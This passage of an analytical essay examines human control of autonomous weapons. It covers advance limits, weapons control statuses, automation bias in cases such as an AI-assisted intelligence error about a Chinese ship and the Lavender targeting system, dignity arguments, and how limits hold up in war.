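Boulanin and colleagues divide the available controls into three groups. The first restricts the weapon itself, by limiting its targets, its area and duration of operation, and its effects, and by including mechanisms that shut it down. The second restricts the weapon's surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. The third consists of supervision and the power to intervene.

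Even if a drone's accuracy stays the same, searching a larger area for longer can lead to many more wrong attacks. Suppose that in each square kilometre, one civilian vehicle an hour passes that looks like an army truck, and that the drone mistakes one in 100 of these for a target. If it searches a square 5 km across for 20 minutes, it meets about eight of them and has about an 8 per cent chance of making a wrong attack. If it searches a square 100 km across for ten hours, it meets 100,000 and, given enough missiles, would make about 1,000 wrong attacks. A limit of two engagements would reduce that to two at most.

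Air-defence forces have long used a similar limit, called a weapons control status. A commander sets the status for the crews under their command and adjusts it as the threat changes.

| Status | What a crew may fire at | What happens to an unidentified contact |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only what attacks them, or what a formal order names | The crew holds fire unless it attacks |
| Weapons tight | Contacts they have identified as hostile | The crew holds fire |
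| Weapons free | Anything they have not identified as friendly | The crew may fire |

("Weapons hold" is a standing restriction, not the emergency order "hold fire".)

Under "free", failure to identify a contact can lead to a shot, while under "tight" it prevents one. The choice between them therefore resembles the choice between negation and approval, but it governs what a crew may shoot at, not who makes the final decision. Under "tight", a battery in automatic mode can still fire by itself at anything it classes as hostile. The status also depends on correct identification. "Weapons tight" would not by itself have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because Patriot had labelled the aircraft a hostile missile.

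Boulanin and colleagues, who want all three kinds of control, raise the strongest objection to relying on advance limits. They argue that earlier decisions cannot replace control at the point of use. A warship or an incoming missile is military by nature, so an hour-old judgement about it will probably still be right. But a house is a lawful target only while the enemy is using it, and a family may move back in. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that people need to supervise the weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings. Armies tried to control landmines with fences and warning signs, but these failed to protect civilians, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

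They also hold that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because everything in the area that fits its target profile is in danger from then on. On this reading, the commander has to weigh the likely civilian harm for every possible target before anyone knows which one the weapon will hit, which is feasible in an empty stretch of sea but close to guesswork in a town.

Adequate supervision takes many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who recommend one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people, a requirement that an army would struggle to meet if it bought drones because it was short of soldiers.

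### People also approve the wrong things

Many people who find a veto too weak would require a human to approve each attack. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), the journalist Joshua Keating argues that this doesn't solve the problem either. He suggests that people who want a human in the loop imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. In Keating's main example from 2026, several people believed a machine's mistake.

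During the war with Iran that spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed this on 18 September. According to *US military AI blunder*, Hindustan Times' summary of CNN's report, a special operations analyst had used a chatbot to examine information about the cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which the officials who received it treated as normal. Armed personnel were ready to board, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the error.

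CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) repeats CNN's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That probably fits the analyst, but it fits the officials less well, since they trusted what looked like a colleague's work and didn't know a machine had helped produce it. Keating writes that CNN's report does not make clear how officials found the mistake. The Hindustan Times summary attributes the discovery to a closer human check, which makes the incident evidence for human review as well as against it. Boarding a ship is slow enough to allow a late check, unlike most engagements in which a supervisor has only seconds.

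Other cases support Keating more strongly. He cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members and was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) refers to reports that officers sometimes spent just 20 seconds checking a target. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, up to 18 of them wrong. The Soufan Center (2026), an American research group, warns that such approval also makes it unclear who is criminally liable for a mistake.

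In the war with Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people rather than AI, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Investigators found that an analyst's note had gone unnoticed and that computer systems had not shared information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. AI may still have contributed by increasing the pace. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but planners had presumably chosen many of those targets earlier, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

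The most persuasive reply comes from Ramos (2026), a soldier who made such a mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* describes how he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in what he was hearing. But he still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

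Keating does not propose removing people from the decision either. His examples are reasons not to treat a human's presence as proof of safety, but they don't favor a veto over approval. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds would probably check no more carefully if the attack could proceed without her approval. In the experiments on simulated drones, requiring approval mostly worked somewhat better than a veto.

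### Does every death need a human decision?

Some people would not accept a veto as enough human control, however accurate the weapon became. Hale (2026), in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*, reports that António Guterres called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants life-and-death decisions to remain exclusively human. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued at a UN meeting in 2016 that a machine that decides when to use force against people treats them as objects, because nobody has deliberately considered whether there is an alternative.

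Boulanin and colleagues identify two separate concerns: the weapon reduces a human being to data that match a profile, and nobody can show mercy. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy who is half asleep and unarmed, but may decide not to. A weapon that fires whenever its conditions are met removes the chance to make that decision.

Critics of the dignity argument answer that an artillery shell cannot show mercy either, and that the dead gain nothing from having been chosen by a human. If a machine would kill half as many civilians, they argue, it would be hard to justify the additional deaths under human control by appealing to dignity. Supporters reply that a person chose where to aim the shell.

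Whether a veto is enough depends on whether mercy or dignity matters more. A veto preserves the chance of mercy if the supervisor has time to decide to spare someone, as she might with live video and ten minutes but not with half a second. If dignity requires a person to approve each death, no veto is enough, however long the supervisor has to use it. Shooting down a missile with nobody aboard raises neither concern, which is why many who make this argument can accept Phalanx.

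Evidence about how drone crews make decisions could narrow this disagreement about principle, though accident statistics can't settle it. Armed forces could examine how often crews call off attacks that would have been lawful, and why. If crews regularly spare people, critics of the dignity argument would have to count the loss of those lives as a harm of removing the human decision. If approval usually takes 20 seconds and nobody considers the person on the screen, supporters would have to admit that human decisions, as armies now make them, do little for dignity. They could still demand better decisions, but they could no longer claim that any human approval is enough to show respect.

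### How reliable are machines outside tests?

Omand and Ramos agree that the sea or the sky is easier for a machine than a city street. They disagree about whether better AI can close that gap. Ramos thinks more data and computing power will not solve the problem of judging intent in ground combat.

Some of the older technical doubts have weakened. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues illustrated the limits of computer vision with a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank, which software of the time could not interpret. Current AI models can explain many such scenes, and this progress supports Omand's change of mind. But explaining a clear photograph is still much easier than judging a figure in a smoky window when the enemy is trying to deceive you.

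A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same recorded scenes from a war that neither had trained for, including deliberate tricks, and compare their answers with what investigators later established. The test would have to be large, because a machine that makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 decisions without a mistake. Results like that from city fighting should lead Ramos to reconsider. Omand should reconsider if the machine did well on familiar scenes but made many more errors in the new war.

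### Do limits survive a war?

Someone who trusts limits set in advance has to believe that commanders will stick to those limits when they are losing. Commanders can loosen a limit in steps that each look harmless. If a commander extends a drone's permitted search time by a fifth every week, a 20-minute limit grows to more than two hours after ten weeks.

Pressure can loosen limits on these systems or tighten them. The US Army dropped its early caution about Patriot's automatic mode, but commanders all but stopped Patriot from firing after the second friendly-fire loss in 2003. Keating reports that the software company Palantir changed its targeting system after Minab so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. In both cases, the tightening came after people had died.

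We lack evidence of how a weapon's limits change over a campaign. An armed force could record every change to the weapon's area, duration, target types and number of engagements, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it. If the limits steadily widened as troops and ammunition ran short, people who rely on them should want some that a field commander can't alter. Sceptics should trust the limits more if they held through the worst months and commanders narrowed them after near misses.

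### Does a faster enemy force the choice?

Omand asks whether European countries can in good conscience send their forces against fully autonomous weapons while denying them the same technology. He states that Russia and China have already fielded weapons with no human in the loop, but he doesn't name any. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* similarly argues that, in cyberattacks, requiring a person to make the decision slows the whole process to human speed, a limit an enemy may not accept. It cites an industry tracker on which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell from a year in about 2021 to a day in 2026. The article concedes that the argument is harder to make for weapons that kill.

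An enemy's speed limits the time a person has to decide whether to shoot down a missile, but not the time to decide whether to hit a parked truck. Other targets fall between these cases. If a mobile rocket launcher will drive away in five minutes, there may be time for a quick approval but not a slow one.

Armed forces could measure the effect of waiting for human approval by replaying recorded engagements with an added delay of 10 seconds, a minute or ten minutes, and counting the targets they would have missed and the friendly lives they would have lost because of each delay. If a minute's delay made little difference outside missile and drone defence, Omand's argument would justify command by negation in those defences and almost nowhere else. If it led to defeat in most battles between drone swarms, people who insist on approval would have to accept those defeats or keep their forces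 out of such battles. Engineers could also examine captured weapons to find out whether Russian and Chinese drones really choose their own targets and how often they attack their own side.
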